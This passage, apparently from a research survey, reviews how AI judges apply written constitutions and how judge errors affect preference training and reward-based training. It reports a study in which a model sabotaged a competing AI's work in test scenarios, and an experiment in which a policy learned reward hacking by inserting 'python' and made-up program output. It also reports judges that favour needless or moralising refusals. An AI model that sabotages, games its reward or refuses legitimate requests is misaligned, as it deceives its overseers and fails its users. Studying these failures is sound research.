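Here $\bar{P}$ is the agreement averaged over all pairs of raters, and $p_j$ is the share of all verdicts that carry label $j$. The three pairs of judges agreed 72.2 percent of the time on average, and 40 percent of all verdicts were flags. Chance agreement is therefore 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52, and kappa is (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42. When three judges split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so an average of 72.2 percent means that all three agreed on only about 58 percent of the answers.

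The scenarios were designed to produce conflict, so judges would presumably agree more on ordinary requests. The judges also assessed answers one at a time, and comparing answers might have been easier.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and concluded that most arose because the judges interpreted the Spec differently, and few because a judge overlooked something. They give no count, but their examples support the claim. In one, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum because everything in it was correct, while Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another, the assistant gives a simplified example of how a bank assesses the risk of a loan. Claude accepted the answer, but o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

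Claude was the stricter judge in the first example and the more lenient one in the second, although it flagged the most answers overall. A developer therefore couldn't reconcile the judges just by adjusting for how strict each one is. A developer who used only one judge would not see this disagreement. The labels might look consistent but reflect one judge's reading of the document, and if that reading differs from what the company meant, they would contain a systematic error.

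By majority vote, the judges flagged all five OpenAI models' answers as unacceptable in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1 percent of those where the five models disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues trace some of these cases to contradictions in the Spec. For example, answering a request for risky technical information may violate a safety principle, but refusing violates the instruction to assume good intentions.

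The opposite problem, where different answers all comply with the Spec, matters at least as much for preference data. When a user in danger asked for help building tools for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused, but all five answers counted as compliant. A judge comparing two of these answers would have to choose using criteria that aren't in the Spec.

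### Disagreement over a single rule

Judges can disagree even when they apply only one rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues took 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, complied with each rule.

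For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to reach consensus in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, they failed in more than 85 percent. One of these requires an answer to clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

This measure is strict, because a single dissenter among five judges breaks the consensus. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13 percent of the time, the five would lack consensus in half of the conversations. A rate of 85 percent is harder to attribute to the strictness of the measure, because independent judges would each have to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time to produce it, unless one judge consistently read the rule differently from the others.

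The rewording by He et al. probably made some of Anthropic's rules harder to apply. Anthropic wrote them for comparing answers, for instance as instructions to choose the answer that most supports equality. He et al. turned them into requirements that each answer must meet. If the answer is a soup recipe, one judge could fail it because it never recognises a right to equality, and another could pass it because nothing in it conflicts with equality. The original rule would be irrelevant to a comparison between two recipes, although the judge would still have to produce a label.

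*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measures agreement on preference pairs directly. Different models given the same principle agreed 82.8 percent of the time on whether it applied to a pair. When both judged that it applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 percent of the time. A single model asked repeatedly agreed with itself 87.0 percent of the time on the first question and 80.5 percent on the second.

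The paper attributes a substantial part of the disagreement between models to different interpretations. But a single model contradicted itself on 19.5 percent of verdicts, and different models disagreed on 27.8 percent, so inconsistency within each model could account for most of the disagreement. This inconsistency is mostly random error, unlike a lasting difference in interpretation, which is systematic.

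### Telling judges how to interpret a rule

Courts have long faced the same problem with statutes, and lawyers have developed principles of interpretation to limit it. He and colleagues adapted 12 of them into instructions for AI judges. A narrow reading keeps to the literal wording, for instance, while a broad one follows the purpose behind it. The researchers tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, measuring disagreement by entropy:

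$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the share of judges who gave verdict $y$. Five judges who all agree have an entropy of 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For all five rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the judges received no instruction on how to interpret the rule. Many of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement over the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

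Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, but this varied by model and rule. For example, most models read the rule against toxicity, racism and other harms narrowly. In some conversations, the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts. An instruction can make judges consistently use either reading, but someone still has to decide which one the constitution's writers intended.

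He and colleagues also had a model rewrite five rules. In this experiment, they measured disagreement by giving one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, each of the 12 interpretive instructions in turn.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
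| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first revision does change what an answer has to do. A neutral account of the history of torture doesn't promote or condone torture, so it meets the revised rule, but it may not discourage or oppose torture as the original requires. Nearly every ordinary answer meets the revised rule, which probably explains much of the new consensus. A rule that no answer could break would have an entropy of zero but be useless. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the rule still expresses its author's intent.

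Testing rules one at a time can also miss problems. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) examines judges that interpret a rule differently depending on whether they see it alone or within a larger set. One of its remedies uses two opposing AI agents. The first revises the whole set of rules to make it less ambiguous, and the second searches for scenarios that the revised text leaves ambiguous.

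### Constitutions of several hundred lines

Another approach is to write a constitution detailed enough to settle disputes in advance. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco does this for content moderation, with a separate constitution for each category of harm. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines and includes the elements that must be present, the order of decisions, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI tool finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts a change, and a person decides whether to accept it.

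The researchers tested three categories on WildChat, with 1,200 conversations for each. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once using a definition of about a paragraph and once using the full constitution. The models judged separately whether anyone intended harm and whether the conversation contained harmful material. These are some of the results for intent, given as disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations:

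| Judge | Category | Short definition | Full constitution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57 times |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 | 24 times |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment | 40.4 | 5.9 | 7 times |
| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent crime | 10.1 | 1.6 | 6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4 times |

Berlin and Swanda emphasise the 57-fold reduction, which is the largest of 30 comparisons. The median reduction is a little over fivefold, which is still a large effect. The models also had an easier task than the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study. Even with the short definitions, the models never disagreed with Claude on more than 66 conversations per 1,000, because most ordinary conversations are clearly harmless.

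The constitutions helped because they covered cases that a short definition leaves open, such as fiction with no real target, hostility toward an AI system, and security questions that could serve either attack or defence. A judge has to be capable enough to apply these exceptions. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, often matched harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed. In 93 percent of its disagreements with Claude, Nano flagged the conversation and Claude did not.

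With the full constitutions, the three strongest models still had 191 disagreements. The researchers examined a random sample and found that most cases were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. The most common type involved role-play directed at real people. Another involved slurs in an educational discussion, where the rule on slurs conflicted with the exception for education. Each constitution also sets a level of caution, such as high or moderate, but the models interpreted these levels differently.

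This result is encouraging for categories that a company can define. It applies less well to the Holocaust account, which requires weighing a user's wishes against respect for someone else's suffering. A developer could add a rule on family testimony, but the next request might involve something the rule doesn't cover, such as a recording of a funeral. Long constitutions may also work best when they refine judgments models already make. The Cisco documents make the usual meaning of harassment more precise, whereas many judges in the tests by Alloula and colleagues disregarded altered policies that reversed the usual meaning of "safe".

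### Whether agreement shows that judges are right

Models are trained on similar text and in similar ways, so they may agree because they make the same mistake, as JEV and GPT-6 did on about 50 items. Shared training probably doesn't explain all of the agreement in Berlin and Swanda's study. The same models agreed less when they used the short definitions, so the text of the constitution must have contributed.

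Comparison with people gives weaker support. Three human annotators and three AI judges applied the same constitutions to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The human annotators disagreed with one another on 301 of every 1,000 cases of non-violent crime, compared with 84 for the AI judges. For harassment, the rates were close, at 43 and 38 per 1,000. The researchers reviewed the 91 cases where the human majority and the AI majority differed, and found that the human annotators often put a conversation in a neighbouring category or reacted to surface features, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers were comparing the verdicts with a document their own company had written.

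Judges can also agree almost perfectly while making many errors. Revisions to the harassment constitution raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.65, still far from the near-unanimity of the strongest models on WildChat. The two figures measure different things and may not come from the same conversations, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't substitute one for the other.

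Alloula and colleagues used a stronger test, in which they changed a definition and checked whether the verdicts changed with it. Berlin and Swanda's comparison of short and long definitions is a mild version of this test, because the long definitions mostly add detail.

Even judges that agree with one another may be making a choice that the constitution left open. He and colleagues found that their five judges split in more than 85 percent of conversations over whether an answer serves humanity's benefit. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) treats this finding as more than a problem of inconsistency. Reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, so a developer who gives a judge that rule is leaving a moral choice to the model. If all five judges had agreed, the model would still have made that choice, and it would have been harder to notice.

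The objection is persuasive for principles this broad. It is weaker for a category like harassment, because a company can openly decide what its product will block, and the judge's task is to apply that decision.

### What counts as an error when people disagree

Researchers who test a judge against human labels usually treat the majority's choice as correct, which hides disagreement among the people who gave the labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures that disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair of answers. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent.

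The researchers examined samples of these pairs and found that more than 75 percent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Annotators' difficulty with factual and other errors in the answers contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24 percent in the HelpSteer2 sample. Much of the disagreement that a preference model treats as noise therefore reflects real differences in what people want.

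The team then gave the pairs to an AI judge that could declare a tie. The table shows how often it chose a winner.

| Human verdicts on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferred opposite answers | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge chose a winner less often when people saw little difference between the answers. But when people strongly preferred opposite answers, it chose a winner at least as often as when they agreed.

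Whether such a verdict is an error depends on the subject. On a factual question, the correct answer stays correct even if three out of four raters prefer the wrong one. On a matter of taste, the best available label is probably the split among raters, so if three out of four prefer answer A, the soft label is 0.75. Recording only A would reflect the majority's preference but wrongly imply that everyone agrees.

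Moral questions are harder to classify. One MultiPref prompt asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejects the practice while the other describes methods. If the constitution has a rule on this, a judge that follows it has applied the text correctly, even if half of the raters object. If it has no such rule, a confident label for either answer has no clear basis.

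A soft label also can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. A label of 0.5 could mean that no one cares which answer is better, or that half of the raters find one answer offensive and the other half find it essential. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained preference models that predict a range of opinions about each answer instead of a single score. Given one pair of answers that divided people and one that didn't, their main version identified the divided pair only 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, while standard preference models did slightly worse than guessing. The new models predicted which answer people chose about as well as the standard ones.

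Judges have consistent preferences on questions that divide people. Where people were split over whether the assistant should comply with a sensitive request, the judge preferred compliance in 68 percent of pairs and refusal in 18 percent. When both responses were refusals, it preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help in 77 percent of pairs, and one that criticised the user's request or values in 65 percent. A refusal that plainly stated the model's inability to help lost 71 percent of the time. An accuracy test could miss these preferences entirely because none of them goes against a clear human majority, but a policy trained on the labels would still learn to refuse the way the judge prefers.

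The judge also tended to penalise clarifying questions. When a request was ambiguous, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for answers that asked what the user meant. A company that wants its assistant to ask first would have to say so in the judge's instructions.

### Medical dilemmas

Principles conflict so often in medicine that doctors have standard terms for these conflicts. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines 400 clinical dilemmas, written with the help of a model, with 400 questions from an existing ethics benchmark. Ten open models answered them, and nine judges scored each answer on four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Each principle had three criteria, scored from 0 to 2.

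Agreement was much higher than on the Model Spec. The average weighted kappa between judges was 0.67, ranging from 0.62 for justice to 0.70 for autonomy. (Weighted kappa treats scores of 0 and 2 as a larger disagreement than scores of 0 and 1.) The researchers also compared the judges with the average scores of three human annotators on 100 items. The correlation was 0.59 for a single judge. For the panel it was 0.76, close to the 0.79 among the annotators themselves.

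The criteria help explain this success. They include whether an answer identifies potential harms, respects the patient's preferences, and considers vulnerable groups, but not whether it resolves the dilemma correctly. Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. An answer that recommends respecting the refusal and one that recommends seeking a court order could both get full marks if each discusses all the considerations. Judges can therefore agree on whether an answer covers the right considerations without agreeing on what the doctor should do.

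This kind of rubric may be a good source of labels, because it rewards careful reasoning and doesn't impose a moral conclusion. But it gives a judge no basis for choosing between two equally thorough answers that reach opposite conclusions. Training on its labels might also teach a policy to mention every consideration, whether or not it matters.

*MedConstBench* also shows that the same constitution can affect models differently. The researchers gave the answering models several texts as instructions, including World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI in health. On the clinical dilemmas, the WHO guidance produced the best overall results for most models but lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25 out of 2. The models were writing answers rather than judging them, so the result doesn't directly measure judging, but it suggests that a developer should retest a constitution when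 changing the model that uses it.

### Rules or explained values

The studies of wording mostly favour specific text, but the two companies with the best-known constitutions have moved toward explaining their values. Anthropic argued in January 2026 that to exercise good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. It acknowledged that rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but warned that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. Askell and colleagues write in the constitution that they hope Claude will usually understand the relevant considerations well enough to construct the rules itself.

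In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. The company also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It kept firm boundaries and a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions.

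Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The best evidence that explaining values helps comes from training the policy rather than the judge. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work, and it misbehaved in 22 percent of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons more often, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

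Another dataset worked equally well, although it was much smaller and less like the tests. Its users faced the ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave them advice in line with the constitution. As Anthropic argued, learning the reasons for a decision seems to help a model apply them elsewhere.

The experiment didn't test whether explanations help a judge compare answers, but Kutasov and colleagues did try using a grader, Anthropic's preference model, to select the training examples. This worked even worse than the selection that had reduced misbehaviour to 15 percent. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. Graders may be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where developers most need their judgement.

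The main advantage of giving a judge rules is that other people can check its verdicts. If a rule prohibits instructions for making a weapon, a reviewer can usually tell whether the judge applied it. If the instruction is to take care, the reviewer and the judge can reasonably disagree. But an explanation can settle a conflict that two rules leave open. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". For the Holocaust account, this would favour doing the rewrite, perhaps with a brief comment about the tone.

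Decided cases could combine some of the advantages of both. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that principles such as justice are too vague to predict what a model will do in a new context, and proposes adding human decisions on a wide range of cases, drawn from different cultures. Cisco's worked examples do something similar within a single category. Readers could also see how the company had resolved each moral conflict and object to it. To be useful, the decisions would have to cover difficult cases of the kind Mowshowitz finds missing from the Model Spec.

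A reasonable approach would use firm rules where a mistake could be catastrophic, detailed definitions for categories that a company can settle for itself, and explained values with decided cases for everything else. Anthropic's approach is already partly like this, with a few absolute prohibitions and more specific guidelines that supplement the constitution. It is uncertain whether judges apply the newer documents more consistently, because He and colleagues tested rules from Anthropic's earlier list, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used a version of the Model Spec from before the reorganisation.

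## What judge errors do to the trained model

If a judge mislabels one pair in six, the harm to the model trained on its labels depends on whether the errors cancel out across similar pairs or keep favouring the same kind of answer. Errors that cancel out may do little harm, but errors that keep favouring one kind of answer may teach the model to mishandle a whole class of requests.

### Random errors

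Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and the judge reverses their choice at random in a fraction $e$ of cases. A label then favours A either because the raters would choose A and the judge gets it right, or because they would choose B and the judge gets it wrong:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the same formula. If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.2, the labels favour A 74 percent of the time. A still comes out ahead, but the Bradley-Terry score difference falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

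$$p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as the judge's error rate $e$ is below one half, errors shrink the better answer's lead in the labels but don't reverse it. At one half the labels carry no information about which answer is better, and above that the judge prefers the worse answer more often.

More labels can make up for a smaller lead. When raters are almost evenly split, the share of $n$ labels that favours A varies by chance by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. Random errors at rate $e$ multiply the lead by $1-2e$, which multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$.

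| Labels reversed at random | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, as a multiple of error-free labels | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

Labels cost less than a cent each, so a developer can easily afford 2.8 times as many. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that for DPO and similar methods, the error rate that training can tolerate approaches one half as the dataset grows, but that training needs many more pairs when the preferred and rejected cases are hard to tell apart.

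### Systematic errors and the same 83 percent

A preference model trained on labels from a judge with a systematic bias learns that bias. Suppose people prefer A in 70 percent of a certain kind of pair, but the judge picks A in only 30 percent. With 100 labels, the estimated preference for A will usually be within 9 points of 30 percent, and with 10,000 labels, within 1 point. More labels therefore make the preference model match the judge more closely without correcting the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about biases that human raters share.

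An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose that of 10,000 pairs, 9,000 are ordinary and 1,000 depend on context, like the zolpidem question. An uneven judge labels 90 percent of the ordinary pairs correctly but only 20 percent of the context-dependent ones. An even judge labels 83 percent of each kind correctly, so both judges have the same overall accuracy of 83 percent.

| | Ordinary pairs | Context-dependent pairs | All pairs |
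|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven judge: correct labels | 8,100 of 9,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 83% |
| Even judge: correct labels | 7,470 of 9,000 | 830 of 1,000 | 83% |
| Uneven judge: score lead of the right answer | +2.2 | −1.4 | |
| Even judge: score lead of the right answer | +1.6 | +1.6 | |

The score leads are calculated on the assumption that every pair has a clear right answer and that the preference model can tell the two kinds of request apart. Under those assumptions, a model trained on the even judge's labels learns the right behaviour on all requests, while one trained on the uneven judge's labels learns the wrong behaviour on a tenth of them.

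Majority voting, a common remedy for random error, makes the uneven judge's problem worse. Suppose the developer has each judge label every pair five times, with independent errors each time, and takes the majority verdict. The even judge's accuracy rises from 83 to 96 percent. The uneven judge's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent on ordinary pairs but falls from 20 to 6 percent on context-dependent ones. Its overall accuracy still rises from 83 to 90 percent, so a developer who looked only at the total would think the voting had worked.

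Real judges can be this uneven. On ContextualJudgeBench, Skywork-70B was far better at rejecting needless refusals than at choosing justified ones. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) describes how a checker that compares answers with a reference can have a low overall error rate and still reject correct answers much more often in one language than in another, so no single correction works for every language.

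The judge's prompt can also push its errors in one direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge saw solved examples before assessing answers. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, its acceptance rate was 20 to 30 points higher than the human consensus, compared with a difference of at most 2.5 points when most showed rejected answers. A developer who had tested only the second prompt would have missed the bias.

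### Experiments with preference labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how random label errors affect the trained policy in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to train a small model on summaries and helpful dialogue. They took the correct labels from a larger preference model, corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of them, and assessed the results with the same preference model.

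When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered the policy's win rate over its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the calculation above, because the number of labels needed quadruples between 40 and 45 percent error while the dataset stays the same size. Even with 45 percent of the labels wrong, the trained policy won more than half of its comparisons.

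AI labels can have error rates in this range. Gao and colleagues list disagreement rates with human labels from earlier work, including 22 percent on Reddit summaries and about 41 percent on helpfulness and safety comparisons from Meta. They also tested errors concentrated on close pairs and random errors in the underlying scores. All the types of error they tested did about the same damage at the same error rate. But none consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the result doesn't cover a judge that prefers jargon or needless refusal, for example.

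Wang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. They reversed labels in two human-labelled datasets and used GPT-5 to compare each DPO-trained policy with the model it started from. The table gives the trained policy's win rate.

| Policy and task | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
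| Qwen3 1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

The true error rates were higher than those in the column headings because some of the original labels were also wrong. If a quarter of them were wrong, reversing 40 percent of all labels at random would raise the error rate to 45 percent. Separate preference models were not always safer. With 40 percent of the dialogue labels reversed, the answer Qwen's preference model picked as the best of 20 lost to the starting model's default answer 56 percent of the time.

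Methods that work well against random errors can do harm when the errors are systematic. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one such method, Dr. DPO, raised Llama's average win rate from 71.4 to 85.3 percent. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested it on a different model, with some labels reversed to favour shorter answers. When at least 20 percent of the labels were reversed, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

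Wang and colleagues' own method did better still against random errors, and their theory allows the error rate to vary between pairs. But the theory requires the rate to stay below one half for every pair, and the uneven judge breaks that condition on context-dependent requests. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that mixing in a small number of human labels doesn't generally remove such a bias either, but they propose a statistical correction that uses human labels more deliberately.

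### Experiments with live scoring

More of the recent experiments concern live scoring, in which a program or a judge marks each answer as right or wrong during training. The marker can wrongly accept a bad answer (a false positive) or wrongly reject a good one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. If the errors are random, they scale the training signal by

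$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

When both error rates equal $e$, $J$ is $1-2e$, the same factor as before. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a policy learns more slowly when $J$ is positive but below 1, drifts when $J$ is zero, and gets worse when $J$ is negative. If the uneven judge marked single answers with the same error rates, its $J$ would be 0.8 on ordinary requests and −0.6 on context-dependent ones.

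Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of training questions, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent. The Qwen result may be too optimistic, because a related model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

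*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found similar tolerance for errors on coding tasks. Error rates of up to 15 percent lowered performance by less than 2 points when the errors affected whole groups of answers to the same prompt. Reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. According to the paper, its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots, which are the main concern with AI judges.

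*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a case closer to that of a model judging its own work. The researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors failed, even with the true error rates.

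The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained OLMo3 7B and Qwen3 1.7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that let them check every answer and control every error. Moderate random errors slowed training, but final accuracy mostly stayed close to the level reached without errors. Systematic false negatives, where the checker marks certain kinds of correct answers wrong, usually had the same effect. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

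Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to include it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent in error-free training. This is a simple case of reward hacking. Rewarding "python" did more harm because the invented program output disrupted the arithmetic, while the policy could add "Certainly" without changing it.

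Another of their experiments shows that a checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. The first checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number, whether too high or too low. The second accepted close answers on one side only. It made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the checker rewarded a consistent over- or underestimate.

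Accuracy still matters for AI judges in live scoring. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Both judges in the 83 percent example would fall between these groups, where the pattern of errors could determine whether training helps.

### Soft labels, clamping and varied principles

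When Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's early assistant, they limited the damage from wrong labels by keeping the judge's probabilities as soft labels, pulling extreme probabilities toward one half, and drawing a new principle for every comparison.

Soft labels help when a judge gives its wrong verdicts lower probabilities than its right ones. Suppose B is the worse response, but the judge gives it a 0.55 probability of being better. A plain label would record B as the winner, as if that probability were 1, while a soft label sets a target score difference of only 0.20. Bai and colleagues suspect that soft labels worked better because their judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, which they checked on 438 test conversations. Soft labels can't do much when a judge gives a wrong verdict a high probability, as even GPT-6 sometimes does.

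The extreme probabilities came from verdicts that followed written reasoning, in which the judge had usually already named a winner. The researchers clamped them, which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. A range of 20 to 80 percent improved the results slightly, and a range of 40 to 60 percent improved them further. The score difference that a label asks for is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the narrower range has a large effect:

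| Judge's probability for A | Score difference without clamping | Score difference with clamping to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping greatly reduces the harm from a confident mistake but doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose the uneven judge always gives one answer 99 percent. On context-dependent pairs, the wrong answer leads by about 1.35 on average without clamping and by 0.24 with it. On ordinary pairs, clamping also reduces the right answer's lead, from 2.1 to 0.32. The policy would still learn the wrong behaviour on context-dependent requests, but less strongly.

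The benefit Bai and colleagues saw may have had little to do with wrong labels. Without clamping, their policies learned to give more extreme responses, and smaller score differences reduce the reward for pushing an answer to extremes. Tests of label smoothing support this reading. Label smoothing replaces a plain label with a fixed probability below 1, as *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) explains, so a 60 percent clamp on plain labels would be an extreme version of it. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, smoothing changed average win rates by between −2.3 and +1.1 points, which is little or no protection against random errors. Bai and colleagues describe their gains only in words, so their size is hard to judge.

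Varying the principles can make some systematic errors closer to random. Suppose 3 of the 16 principles lead the judge to the wrong answer on a certain kind of request. If the developer used one of those three for every label, the judge would mislabel every request of that kind. If the developer draws a principle at random each time, about 81 percent of the labels favour the right answer, and the preference model can learn the correct order. This works only for errors that come from a particular principle. If the judge misunderstands the request itself, it will probably make the same mistake under all 16.

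### Feedback compared with imitation

A developer with access to a strong model can avoid preference labels by having that model write answers and training the policy to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether AI feedback adds anything to this simpler method.

At the time, developers often trained a policy first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this procedure with several open base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. They trained each model to imitate GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts, then trained it on GPT-4's labels for the rest. For most base models, the win rate on a test of everyday instructions was more than 10 points higher than when the model was trained only to imitate GPT-3.5 on all the prompts.

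Policies trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well as or better than policies that first imitated a weaker model and then trained on GPT-4's preference labels. When a policy had first imitated GPT-4, adding GPT-4's labels brought little or no further gain. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. This was even though the test favoured feedback, since the model that supplied the labels also assessed the results. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a judge that was stronger than the model the policy had first imitated.

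The study suggests that a judge can only choose among the answers it sees, and illustrates this with a simulated choice among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference labels on the student's answers improve the student, but it remains well below the teacher because it seldom produces an answer good enough to reinforce. Imitating the teacher gives the student good answers directly.

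This argument depends on having a better model to imitate, and a lab training its strongest model doesn't have one. AI feedback can still help there. In Constitutional AI, the policy trained on the judge's preferences was significantly more harmless than the policy trained only to imitate the model's own rewritten answers. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model improved over three versions by training on its own judgments. Sharma and colleagues themselves expect feedback to be useful for goals such as safety, and when the labels are good and the answers are varied enough to include strong ones.

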